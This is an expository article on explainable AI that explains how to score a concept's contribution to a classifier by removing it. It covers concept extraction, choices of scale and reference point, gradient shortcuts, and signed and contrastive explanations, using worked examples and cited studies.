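# Scoring a concept by removing it, and whether an explainer trained to match a model is faithful

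## What it means to score a concept by removing it

A removal score measures how much one concept, such as stripes in a photograph or a negative tone in a review, contributed to a classifier's prediction. A researcher runs the classifier on the original input, removes the concept, runs the classifier again, and subtracts the second output from the first. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. Some other tools in the field instead train a separate, simpler component to reproduce the classifier's outputs, then read each concept's relevance from that component's weights. Some designers of these tools argue that this training makes the explanations faithful to the model.

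### The classifier and where to cut it

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifiers at issue here are neural networks, which pass the input through a stack of layers. Each layer does a fairly simple calculation on the numbers from the layer below, and the numbers it produces are its activations. At the top, the network produces one raw score for each class, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

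$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. If zebra, horse and donkey have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Because the layers run in sequence, a researcher can cut the network between any two of them. The layers below the cut form the encoder $g$, which turns the input $x$ into activations $a = g(x)$, and the layers above it form the head $h$, which turns those activations into class outputs. The whole network is therefore $f(x) = h(g(x))$. For example, the image network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or roughly 150,000 numbers. After the last of the layers that slide small filters across the image, 9,216 numbers remain, and the few layers above turn them into probabilities for 1,000 kinds of object.

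Cutting the network is useful because a concept that is hard to isolate in pixels can be much easier to isolate in activations. When Zeiler and Fergus traced what activates each layer of their network, they found corners and edges at layer 2, textures at layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs at layer 4, and whole objects at layer 5. One filter in layer 5 responded to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it. So a researcher can remove "grass" either by painting over it in the photograph and running the whole network, or by altering the activations at layer 5 and running only the head.

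### What counts as a concept

In this literature, a concept is a feature that a person could name and that the network represents by a single unit, a direction or a learned component. A unit is one of the numbers, or activations, in a layer. The 9,216 activations for one image are the coordinates of a point in a 9,216-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along the "stripes" direction, the more strongly stripes are present.

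Researchers find concepts in roughly three ways. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) reviews many of the methods for images. One way starts from labelled examples. To find a concept such as stripes, researchers run pictures with and without stripes through the encoder and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. In Network Dissection, people instead outline every patch of a concept such as grass in a set of images, and a unit counts as a grass detector if the places where it is most active overlap enough with the outlines.

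Another way is to factorise the activations, which requires no labels. Invertible Concept-Based Explanation stacks the activations from many images into a table $V$, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each filter. It then approximates $V$ as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, $V \approx SP$. Each row of $P$ is a direction, and $S$ records how much of each direction is present at each position.

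A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does a related job. It rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from the few that are nonzero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once.

A removal score for stripes is a score for a direction, unit or component that somebody has labelled "stripes". With factorisation and sparse autoencoders, a person names a component after looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the name may not fit. With labelled examples, a person chooses the name first and then uses the examples to find the direction. This doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a concept activation vector depends on which pictures served as the "without stripes" set.

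### The score itself

For a concept $c$ and a class $k$, the idea fits in one line:

$$\text{removal score} = f_k(x) - f_k(x \text{ without } c)$$

When the concept is removed inside the network, the score uses the head instead of the whole model and is $h_k(a) - h_k(a \text{ without } c)$. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a zebra probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.35 when the stripes are removed. The removal score of stripes for zebra is then 0.55. If removing the stripes had raised the probability, the score would be negative, meaning that the stripes had counted against the class.

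Averaging the difference over many inputs gives a score for the model's general behaviour. Gupta and Narayanan describe a version that Goyal and colleagues proposed, the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x \mid do(c=1))] - \mathbb{E}[f(x \mid do(c=0))]$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, in which someone sets the concept to present or absent and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A toy set of images where vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green shows why this is needed. If a classifier uses only orientation, repainting the lines doesn't change its answer. Yet it can still get a high score for colour from the usual test with concept activation vectors, which measures how the logit responds to a tiny step in the concept's direction. Colour and orientation always occur together in these images, so the direction for one picks up the other.

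In all these formulas, "without" a concept means with a replacement value in its place, because a network can only run on a full set of numbers. The choice of that value can change the score.

### From Mill to 26 methods

John Stuart Mill described the underlying logic in the nineteenth century as the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every circumstance but one, and the effect occurs only in the case with the extra circumstance, then that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. For example, if a healthy man dies the moment a bullet enters his heart, we can tell without statistics that the bullet killed him.

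Mill thought that nature rarely supplies two cases that differ in only one respect, but that experiments easily produce them. A neural network is close to an ideal subject for such experiments, because a researcher can run it twice on the same input with one thing changed. But Mill also warned that an effect may come from the means of making the change rather than from the change itself, though he expected further experiments to settle such cases. The same doubt applies to neural networks. Covering a dog's face with a grey patch removes the face but also adds a patch, so any change in the network's output may be due to the patch.

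Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, applied this kind of reasoning to single predictions. Their method calculates each feature value's contribution by comparing the model's prediction with the one it would make if that value were unknown.

Zeiler and Fergus removed parts of photographs to test whether their network located the object or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

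In one of the other two photographs, which showed a car, the strongest layer 5 feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, which showed several objects, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the prediction depended on the dog. Looking only for the most active feature would have identified the wrong cause in two of the three photographs. The sample is small, but it supports intervening on a network as well as looking at it.

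By 2020 the idea had spread a long way. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work by withholding features from a model and measuring the effect. They also made the link to Mill, which they said earlier work had overlooked. On their account, three choices fully specify any such method:

- how it removes features, for instance by setting them to zero or by averaging over other values they might have had;
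- which behaviour of the model it tracks, for instance the probability of a class or the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are);
- how it summarises the results, for instance by removing each feature alone or by combining removals of many different groups.

Five of the 26 show the range:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour tracked | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (the grey square) | Zeros | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
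| PredDiff | Average over values that are likely given the other features | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| LIME, for images | Default values | One prediction | Fit an additive model |
| SHAP | Average over a distribution of values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over values from the data, ignoring the other features | Loss over a whole dataset | Remove each feature alone |

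The Shapley value comes from game theory. It is a feature's average effect over all possible orders of adding the features to the model one at a time.

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), arranges the methods in a grid of removal techniques against summary techniques and points out that every empty cell represents a workable new method.

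These choices also affect the explanation. Covert and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained its predictions with 30 combinations of removal and summary techniques. Most of the removal techniques gave similar explanations, but filling in default values or averaging uniformly over all possible values gave very different ones.

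Their framework deals with features of the input, such as a patient's age, but it can be applied to concepts with little difficulty. It shows which choices the definition of the removal score fixes and which it leaves open. The score measures how the output for one class changes when a single concept is removed, but its definition doesn't specify how to remove the concept. Two people can therefore both report "the removal score of stripes" after running different experiments.

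### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can be good in several senses, three of which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model's output depends on. Fidelity is how closely the outputs of a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the one under study, match that model's outputs. Plausibility is whether the explanation convinces people.

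The coloured lines show how fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose a surrogate for the orientation classifier uses only colour. On those images it always gives the classifier's answer, so its fidelity is perfect. Its explanation, "red, therefore vertical", is also plausible, because colour is the first thing most people would notice in the pictures. But the explanation is false, because the classifier ignores colour, and the two models would disagree on a green vertical line. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass under them, a reader may mistake a correct report of this for a faulty explanation.

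Published work uses these words inconsistently. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) defines faithfulness much as above, as accurately representing how the trained model works. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) likewise separates faithfulness to the model from usefulness to humans. But *TraNCE* (2025), which explains image networks through learned concepts, deems concepts faithful when they score high on both fidelity and coherence, its term for consistency. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) equates faithfulness with the concepts' predictive capacity, meaning how well they support the right prediction. The colour surrogate could do very well by either of these last two standards on the images it came from. Readers who see a method called "faithful" therefore have to check what its designers measured.

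### Two claims

One claim that runs through this work is that removal measures what the model uses. Mill's logic supports this claim. If the model's output doesn't depend on a concept, swapping the concept for something else changes nothing, so its score is zero. This result is less reliable when a method withholds several features together. Covert and colleagues warn that if the method averages the model's output over likely values of the withheld features, given those that remain, a feature can look important although the model never uses it. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode. When income is withheld, postcode still helps to predict it, so postcode gets credit anyway. To study the model's own mechanism, Covert and colleagues suggest removal techniques that intervene on a feature without regard to what usually accompanies it.

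The other claim is that training an explainer to match the model's outputs makes it faithful. Kumar and colleagues feed their learned concepts back into the trained model and penalise any difference in its output, in order "to increase the faithfulness" of the explanations. Their explainer has an advantage over the colour surrogate because it works from the model's own activations and sends its concepts through the model's own upper layers. But a low training loss can't establish whether that advantage is enough to rule out a wrong explanation with the right outputs.

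## How the score is computed

To score the concepts in one photograph, a researcher runs the encoder once and the head many times. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the photograph through the encoder and record the activations $a$ at the cut.
2. Write $a$ as a sum of concept components plus a remainder, which is whatever the concepts fail to account for.
3. Run the head on $a$ and note the output for the class of interest.
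4. Subtract one component from $a$ and run the head again.
5. Subtract this new output from the output noted in step 3. The result is the concept's removal score.
6. Put the component back, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next concept.

In symbols, the split in step 2 is

$$a = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\, p_i + r$$

where $p_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, the coefficient $s_i$ is how strongly the concept is present, $b$ is a constant offset (often zero) and $r$ is the remainder. The removal score of concept $i$ for class $k$ is then

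$$R_{i,k} = h_k(a) - h_k(a - s_i\, p_i)$$

Subtracting the whole component is the same as setting the coefficient to zero, though some researchers set it to an average instead. With $m$ concepts, the procedure takes one run of the encoder and $m + 1$ runs of the head. If a concept's coefficient is already zero, subtracting its component changes nothing, so its score is zero and the head run for that concept can be skipped.

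### Splitting the activations into concepts

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the common ways of finding concepts without labels all solve one problem, which is to rebuild a table of activations $A$ from coefficients $S$ and directions $P$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{S,\,P}\; \lVert A - SP \rVert^2$$

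The methods place different constraints on $S$ and $P$. K-means clustering gives each image exactly one concept, so removing that concept removes everything. Principal component analysis makes the directions perpendicular. Non-negative factorisation only allows concepts to add to one another. To score a new image with a factorisation, the researcher keeps $P$ fixed and solves for the coefficients $s$ that best rebuild $a$. The reconstruction is $\hat a = \sum_i s_i p_i$ and the remainder is $r = a - \hat a$.

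A sparse autoencoder calculates the coefficients directly. In the TopK version,

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b$$

where TopK keeps the largest few values and sets the rest to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $p_i$. If the autoencoder has thousands of features but keeps 64, a researcher needs only 64 removals for one set of activations. In a language model each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activations, so the researcher must also decide whether to remove a feature at one position or throughout the text.

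A concept activation vector comes with a direction but no list of other concepts, so there's no sum to take a component out of. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define removal for such cases as the smallest change to the activations that brings the concept's own activation to zero. When that activation is the product $v \cdot a$ for a direction $v$, the answer is

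$$a \text{ without } v = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

The formula from Li and colleagues can give a different result from subtracting a component, even for the same direction. Suppose stripes have the direction $(1, 0)$, grass has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and an image contains two units of stripes and one of grass, so $a = (2.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting the stripes component leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is pure grass. The formula leaves $(0, 0.8)$, because it also removes the part of grass that lies along the stripes direction. The two procedures may therefore give stripes different scores in the same network.

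### Wolf, fox and dog

In this invented example, a classifier chooses between wolf, fox and dog. Its head is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, and the concepts rebuild the activations exactly. Each concept therefore adds a fixed amount to each logit, and removing the concept subtracts that amount.

The photograph shows pointed ears, a grey coat and snow. Together they give logits of 5 for wolf, 3 for fox and 1 for dog, and softmax turns these into a wolf probability of 0.867. The triples in the table are in the order wolf, fox, dog. The last three columns give the removal score for wolf on different scales.

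| Concept removed | What it had added | Logits left | Wolf probability left | Score in probability | Score in logit | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1, 3, 0 | 4, 0, 1 | 0.936 | −0.069 | 1 | −0.81 |
| Grey coat | 3, −1, 1 | 2, 4, 0 | 0.117 | 0.750 | 3 | 3.89 |
| Snow | 1, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.023 | 1 | 0.19 |

The coat matters most on every scale. Without it, the classifier would call the animal a fox. The ears and snow each add 1 to the wolf logit, so they score the same on that scale. In probability, snow has a small positive score, but the ears have a negative one because they add even more to the fox logit.

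### Probability, logit or log-odds

The log-odds of a class with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They increase with $p$, so a removal score has the same sign whether it is measured in probability or log-odds, but its size can be very different.

Suppose removing a concept lowers the wolf probability from 0.9999 to 0.9991. The score is 0.0008 in probability but about 2.2 in log-odds, because the odds fall from about 10,000 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1. The same fall in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.50. Probability can't exceed 1, so when a model is very confident, removing even a concept that supplies a lot of the evidence may barely change the probability.

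The right scale depends on the purpose. At 0.9991 the classifier still predicts "wolf" with near certainty, so someone who only wants to know whether the concept affects the decision can reasonably ignore the change. Log-odds are better for comparing how much evidence different concepts supply, especially across images where the model's confidence differs.

The raw logit is simple to work with, and with a linear head the concepts' logit scores add up to the class's logit (1 + 3 + 1 = 5 for wolf). Scores in probability don't add up this way. However, a class's logit can rise while its probability falls, if the logits of other classes rise more. If a concept added 5 to every logit, its logit score would be 5, but removing it would leave every probability unchanged.

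Researchers often avoid this problem by comparing logits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studies image networks, subtracts the mean logit over all classes from the target class's logit. In the wolf example, this would give the ears −0.33, the coat 2 and the snow 0.33, so the ears count against wolf again. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies how a small language model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are", and measures the difference between the two words' log probabilities. The same measure for wolf and fox gives snow a score of zero, because snow helps both animals equally. That score is correct for explaining why the model preferred wolf to fox, but it doesn't explain why the model preferred wolf to dog.

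Li and colleagues also consider the model's loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole set of output probabilities changes. The divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a concept counted for or against a class.

### The remainder and the reference point

The concepts rebuild the activations exactly in the wolf example, but only approximately in real networks. A careless choice of reference point can then include the reconstruction error in the score.

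Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.82 when a researcher feeds the head the reconstruction $\hat a$ instead of the original activations, and to 0.78 when they also remove one concept from the reconstruction. The concept's score is 0.04 if they subtract 0.78 from the reconstruction's 0.82, and 0.12 if they subtract it from the original 0.90. The larger score includes 0.08 that comes from leaving out the remainder, not from removing the concept.

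Comparing the original with an altered reconstruction is a mistake, because starting from the original's probability of 0.90 instead of the full reconstruction's 0.82 adds 0.08 to every concept's score. A concept that does nothing would score 0.08. If removing a concept from the reconstruction raised the probability to 0.85, the concept's score should be −0.03, but subtracting from 0.90 would make it +0.05.

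There are two sound ways to do it. One is to use the reconstruction on both sides:

$$h_k(\hat a) - h_k(\hat a - s_i\, p_i)$$

Fel and colleagues run the head on the reconstruction in this way. Marks and colleagues instead keep the remainder on both sides, as in the procedure at the start of this section, and treat it as one more part of the network whose effect they can measure. With a linear head, both methods give the same logit score because the remainder cancels. They can differ when the head is nonlinear or when the score is in probabilities.

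I think keeping the remainder describes the original model better, because a score from the reconstruction describes how the head treats activations that differ from the model's own. The size of the difference depends on the method. Fel and colleagues found relative reconstruction errors of 0.57 to 0.75, where zero would be perfect, for non-negative factorisation near the top of three image networks. The sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained left 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and dropping the remainders from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model.

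A small remainder can be misleading too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on ten language models. In some of the models, a few enormous activations put almost all the variance along a single direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

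Delisle and Tan scored each feature by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token than it did with the complete reconstruction. The complete reconstruction is the correct reference point, but the results were still unstable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-scoring features had no match when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

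Delisle and Tan's explanation is that each autoencoder builds the dominant direction out of several features that point only partly along it. The remaining parts of these features cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and makes the model perform worse, but this damage is due more to the autoencoder than to the model. In four models, they removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage.

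Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, hadn't shown low recurrence to begin with. Keeping the remainder probably wouldn't fix the problem, since subtracting a feature shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the remainder is kept. So a removal score can be calculated correctly even when the "concept" is an accident of how someone split up the activations.

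### Ablation-CAM

Removal inside a network doesn't require a learned list of concepts. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, removed the network's own channels. A channel is the map of activations that one filter produces. As *Cluster-CAM* (2023) sets out the method, the weight of channel $n$ for class $c$ is

$$\alpha_n^c = \frac{S_c - S_{c,n}}{S_c}$$

where $S_c$ is the class score for the intact network and $S_{c,n}$ is the score without the channel. If the score falls from 12 to 9, the weight is 0.25. Desai and Ramaswamy used the weights to combine the channels into a rough heatmap of the image regions that mattered for the class. They were responding to criticism of earlier heatmap methods, which took their weights from gradients.

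The numerator is a removal score, and dividing turns it into a fraction of the original score. This is convenient but a little arbitrary if the scores are logits, because adding 10 to every logit changes no probability but would turn the 0.25 into 3/22, or about 0.14. The ranking of channels within one image stays the same as long as the original score is positive.

Using channels as concepts leaves no remainder, because the channels are the activations. But a channel may not correspond to anything a person could name. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) nevertheless treat every channel as a concept in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They calculate relevance with a faster method that works backwards from the output, then check it by removal. They switch off the most relevant channels one after another, leaving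 each one off, and record how much the class logit changes.

Speed is a concern for Ablation-CAM and similar methods. According to *Cluster-CAM*, they need hundreds or even thousands of forward passes per image, while methods that use gradients need one.

### Gradients instead of separate runs

Large language models require far more computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running the model once for each activation to explain one answer is impractical.

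A shortcut known as attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each activation. Treating that rate as constant over the whole removal gives

$$R_{i,k} \approx s_i\, p_i \cdot \nabla h_k(a)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradient, and each concept then needs only a multiplication. If the replacement value comes from another input, a second forward pass is needed to record it. Marks and colleagues define the effect as the altered output minus the original, so their scores have the opposite sign from those here.

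With a linear head, the estimate is exact for logits but not for probabilities. In the wolf example, the gradient gives 0.434 for the coat (actual removal gave 0.750), 0.014 for snow (actual 0.023), and −0.190 for ears (actual −0.069). The signs and the order are right, but the sizes are quite inaccurate.

Marks and colleagues use a more accurate variant based on integrated gradients. It averages the gradient at ten points as the component goes from fully present to fully removed. For the coat, this gives 0.746, compared with the true 0.750. In their language model, the one-gradient version was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, and the averaged version largely fixed this.

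They also used the estimates to improve a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions but had learned from data in which gender always matched the profession. A person looked through the features with large estimated effects and picked out those irrelevant to the task, and the researchers then actually removed them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, not far above chance. At least in this case, the estimates had identified features that the classifier was using.

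Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the shortcut more directly on four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders, keeping the remainder throughout. For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature raised this to 0.403, for a removal score of −0.054. Another feature ranked first by how it varied with the output, but removing it hardly changed the probability. The gradient predicted both results closely.

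Guo and colleagues chose that example after the main analysis, so their overall figures are better evidence. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between each feature's activation and the output were right in 17–35%. This is a good reason to use gradients rather than correlations, but predicting the sign is a fairly weak test of a score that people use to rank concepts.

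Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the shortcut misses components that matter. The first is saturation, where the output has levelled off, so the gradient is near zero even though removing the component would have a large effect. The second is cancellation, where a component may influence the output along several routes with opposite effects, and a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look close to zero. To handle saturation in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, they recalculate the attention step exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. To handle cancellation, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

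Other corrections change the gradient. *RelP* (2025) replaces it with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing a prediction's score back through the network. On a standard language task, this came closer to the results of real interventions than ordinary attribution patching. It also found feature circuits (the sets of connected features behind a behaviour) about as well as integrated gradients, with less computation.

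Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, have especially noisy gradients. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* corrected these gradients and raised the share of the model's behaviour that the selected features could reproduce by up to 1.6 times.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that removing a sparse autoencoder feature in one layer usually changes which features the next layer's TopK autoencoder keeps. The standard gradient calculation misses most of this switching. A calculation that also predicts the new selection cut the error at full removal from 0.842 to 0.050. When the researchers scaled a feature down to 0.9 of its value, few features switched and both calculations did well. A gradient calculation can therefore pass a test that uses small changes and still fail at full removal.

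For these reasons, Kramár and colleagues use the gradient as a filter. They rank the components by estimated effect, then perform the real intervention on the top-ranked ones to rule out false positives. They also intervene on random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

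## When a concept counts against a class

A negative removal score means that the class became more probable when the concept was removed. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) treats the removed feature as evidence against the class. Removing it also removes "potentially conflicting or irritating information", so the classifier becomes more certain. This reading is often right, but a negative score can arise in three ways, one of which has little to do with the concept.

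### Where the minus sign comes from

A concept can lower the class's own logit. In the wolf example, the grey coat lowers the fox logit by 1. Removing the coat raises the probability of fox from 0.117 to 0.867, so its removal score for fox is −0.750. If the removal had changed only the fox logit, the probability would have risen to just 0.265. Most of the remaining rise comes from the wolf logit, which falls by 3.

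A concept can also raise the class's logit but raise a rival's logit more. The pointed ears add 1 to the wolf logit and 3 to the fox logit. Removing them lowers the wolf logit from 5 to 4 but raises the wolf probability from 0.867 to 0.936, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Without the ears, wolf's lead over dog shrinks from 4 to 3, but its lead over fox, which was the closer rival, grows from 2 to 4.

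The ears therefore score +1 on the logit scale and −0.069 in probability, and both figures are correct. The logit score measures the raw support the ears give wolf, while the probability score measures their effect on wolf relative to the other classes. The statement "ears counted against wolf" is ambiguous unless the scale is named.

Finally, the replacement value can add evidence. Suppose a researcher covers the snow with a grey square, and the classifier responds as if the image showed a third more grey coat. Removing the snow alone would lower the wolf probability to 0.844, but the square raises it to 0.942. Snow then scores −0.075 instead of +0.023, although it never counted against wolf. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out that black pixels can also carry meaning in natural images, which makes it unclear whether a model is responding to the black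 or to the missing concept.

Recording every logit before and after the removal separates the first two cases. If the class's own logit rose, the concept was lowering it. If that logit fell while the class's probability rose, a rival class's logit fell further. Either result could still be an effect of whatever replaced the concept, so it's worth repeating the removal with a different replacement.

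### Red for, blue against

Zintgraf and colleagues designed prediction difference analysis to show signed evidence on the image itself. It extends the method of Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko from single features to patches of an image. A small window, typically 10 by 10 pixels, slides across the photograph. At each position the method fills the window with ten samples of what might plausibly be there, given the surrounding pixels, and averages the resulting class probabilities. The score is the "weight of evidence":

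$$\text{WE} = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x \text{ without the window})$$

This is the log-odds removal score with logarithms to base 2, so the ears would score −1.17 for wolf. Each pixel gets the average score of all the windows that covered it. The map shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

For a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "cockatoo", the map coloured the bird's face red and parts of its body blue. The network's second choice was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues think the white body was most likely evidence for that class. If so, the body is like the ears in the wolf example, but a map for cockatoo alone can't confirm this, because the body might instead have lowered the cockatoo logit directly.

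They also compared maps made from the logits with maps made from the probabilities, this time with the network AlexNet. For a photograph of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant, and their logit maps looked much alike because the same features support all three. The probability maps differed, and the ears separated the top class from the other two.

A region that is blue for one network may not be blue for another. In an earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a penguin's head counted for "penguin" in the network VGG and against it in AlexNet. The sign is also hard to interpret when the window is very small. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but Zintgraf and colleagues recommend larger windows for seeing which parts of an image count for or against a class.

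### Comparing two classes

The ambiguity over the ears disappears once the question names a rival. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) puts the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" For two classes, the softmax denominators cancel:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{wolf}}}{p_{\text{fox}}} = z_{\text{wolf}} - z_{\text{fox}}$$

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities, so the difference has the same sign on both scales. The table gives each concept's score on these differences.

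| Concept | Wolf minus fox | Wolf minus dog | Wolf minus weighted rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | −2 | 1 | −1.64 |
| Grey coat | 4 | 2 | 3.76 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

The ears count against wolf when the alternative is fox and for wolf when the alternative is dog.

The last column uses a method from Wang and Wang (2022) for cases with several rivals. If a concept adds $\delta_k$ to the logit of class $k$, its weighted contrast for class $t$ is

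$$\delta_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \delta_s$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the probability that rival $s$ would have if class $t$ were not an option. Here fox gets a weight of 0.88 and dog gets 0.12. For small changes, the weighted contrast always has the same sign as the change in the class's probability. For full removal this isn't guaranteed, though the signs do match in this example.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. In one, they slightly changed the pixels of test images in the direction an explanation marked as favouring the correct class. Following the ordinary gradient of the logit raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast, or a contrast with the strongest rival class alone, raised the probability and the accuracy.

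In another, they used a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird and chose photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as positive or negative for a species, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the probability belonging to the top two. These are the results for heatmaps from a gradient method named Grad-CAM:

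| Species explained | Original share | Positive regions kept: ordinary | Positive regions kept: contrastive | Negative regions kept: ordinary | Negative regions kept: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the evidence against a species should lower its share. For the second species, the ordinary heatmap instead raised it from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring may explain some of this, since it destroys evidence for both species and could bring their shares closer to equal. But the contrastive heatmap was tested with the same blurring and still lowered the share to 0.199.

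Ordinary explanations can fail to separate classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that layer-wise relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a photograph of both animals, while a contrastive version distinguished the two classes.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, found the same problem with learned concepts. Their explanations of "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" both consisted mostly of noses, eyes and ears. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that supported each breed and extracted concepts from the malamute side of the boundary. These included grass and what looked like the tops of human heads, neither of which is related to the breed.

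To test the human heads, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 photographs that the network had labelled "husky". As a control, they pasted in a black shape instead.

| Version of the photographs | Average husky probability | Average malamute probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With the black shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |
| With the person | 0.265 | 0.265 |

Covering part of the photograph lowered the husky score by 0.035, while adding the person lowered it by 0.112 and also raised the malamute score. So the person counted against husky beyond the effect of the covering. But the person came from a photograph that the network had labelled "malamute", so something else in the pasted crop may have contributed.

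The same researchers tried removal on a network that detects tumours in stained tissue. They masked the 20% of pixels that most favoured trichoblastoma over basal cell carcinoma, two tumours that look alike. The average peak prediction for carcinoma rose from 0.013 to 0.408, as expected if the masked features had counted against carcinoma, although 20% was the most effective of several mask sizes. The reverse test failed because masking the features that favoured carcinoma lowered the predictions for both tumours.

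### Methods that drop the sign

Many explanation methods discard the negative evidence. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, weights each channel's map $A^k$ by its average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ for the class, adds the maps together and applies a function named ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU made sense for Selvaraju and colleagues because they wanted to locate the object, and negative pixels probably belong to other categories in the image. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes covered more than the intended class and located it less accurately.

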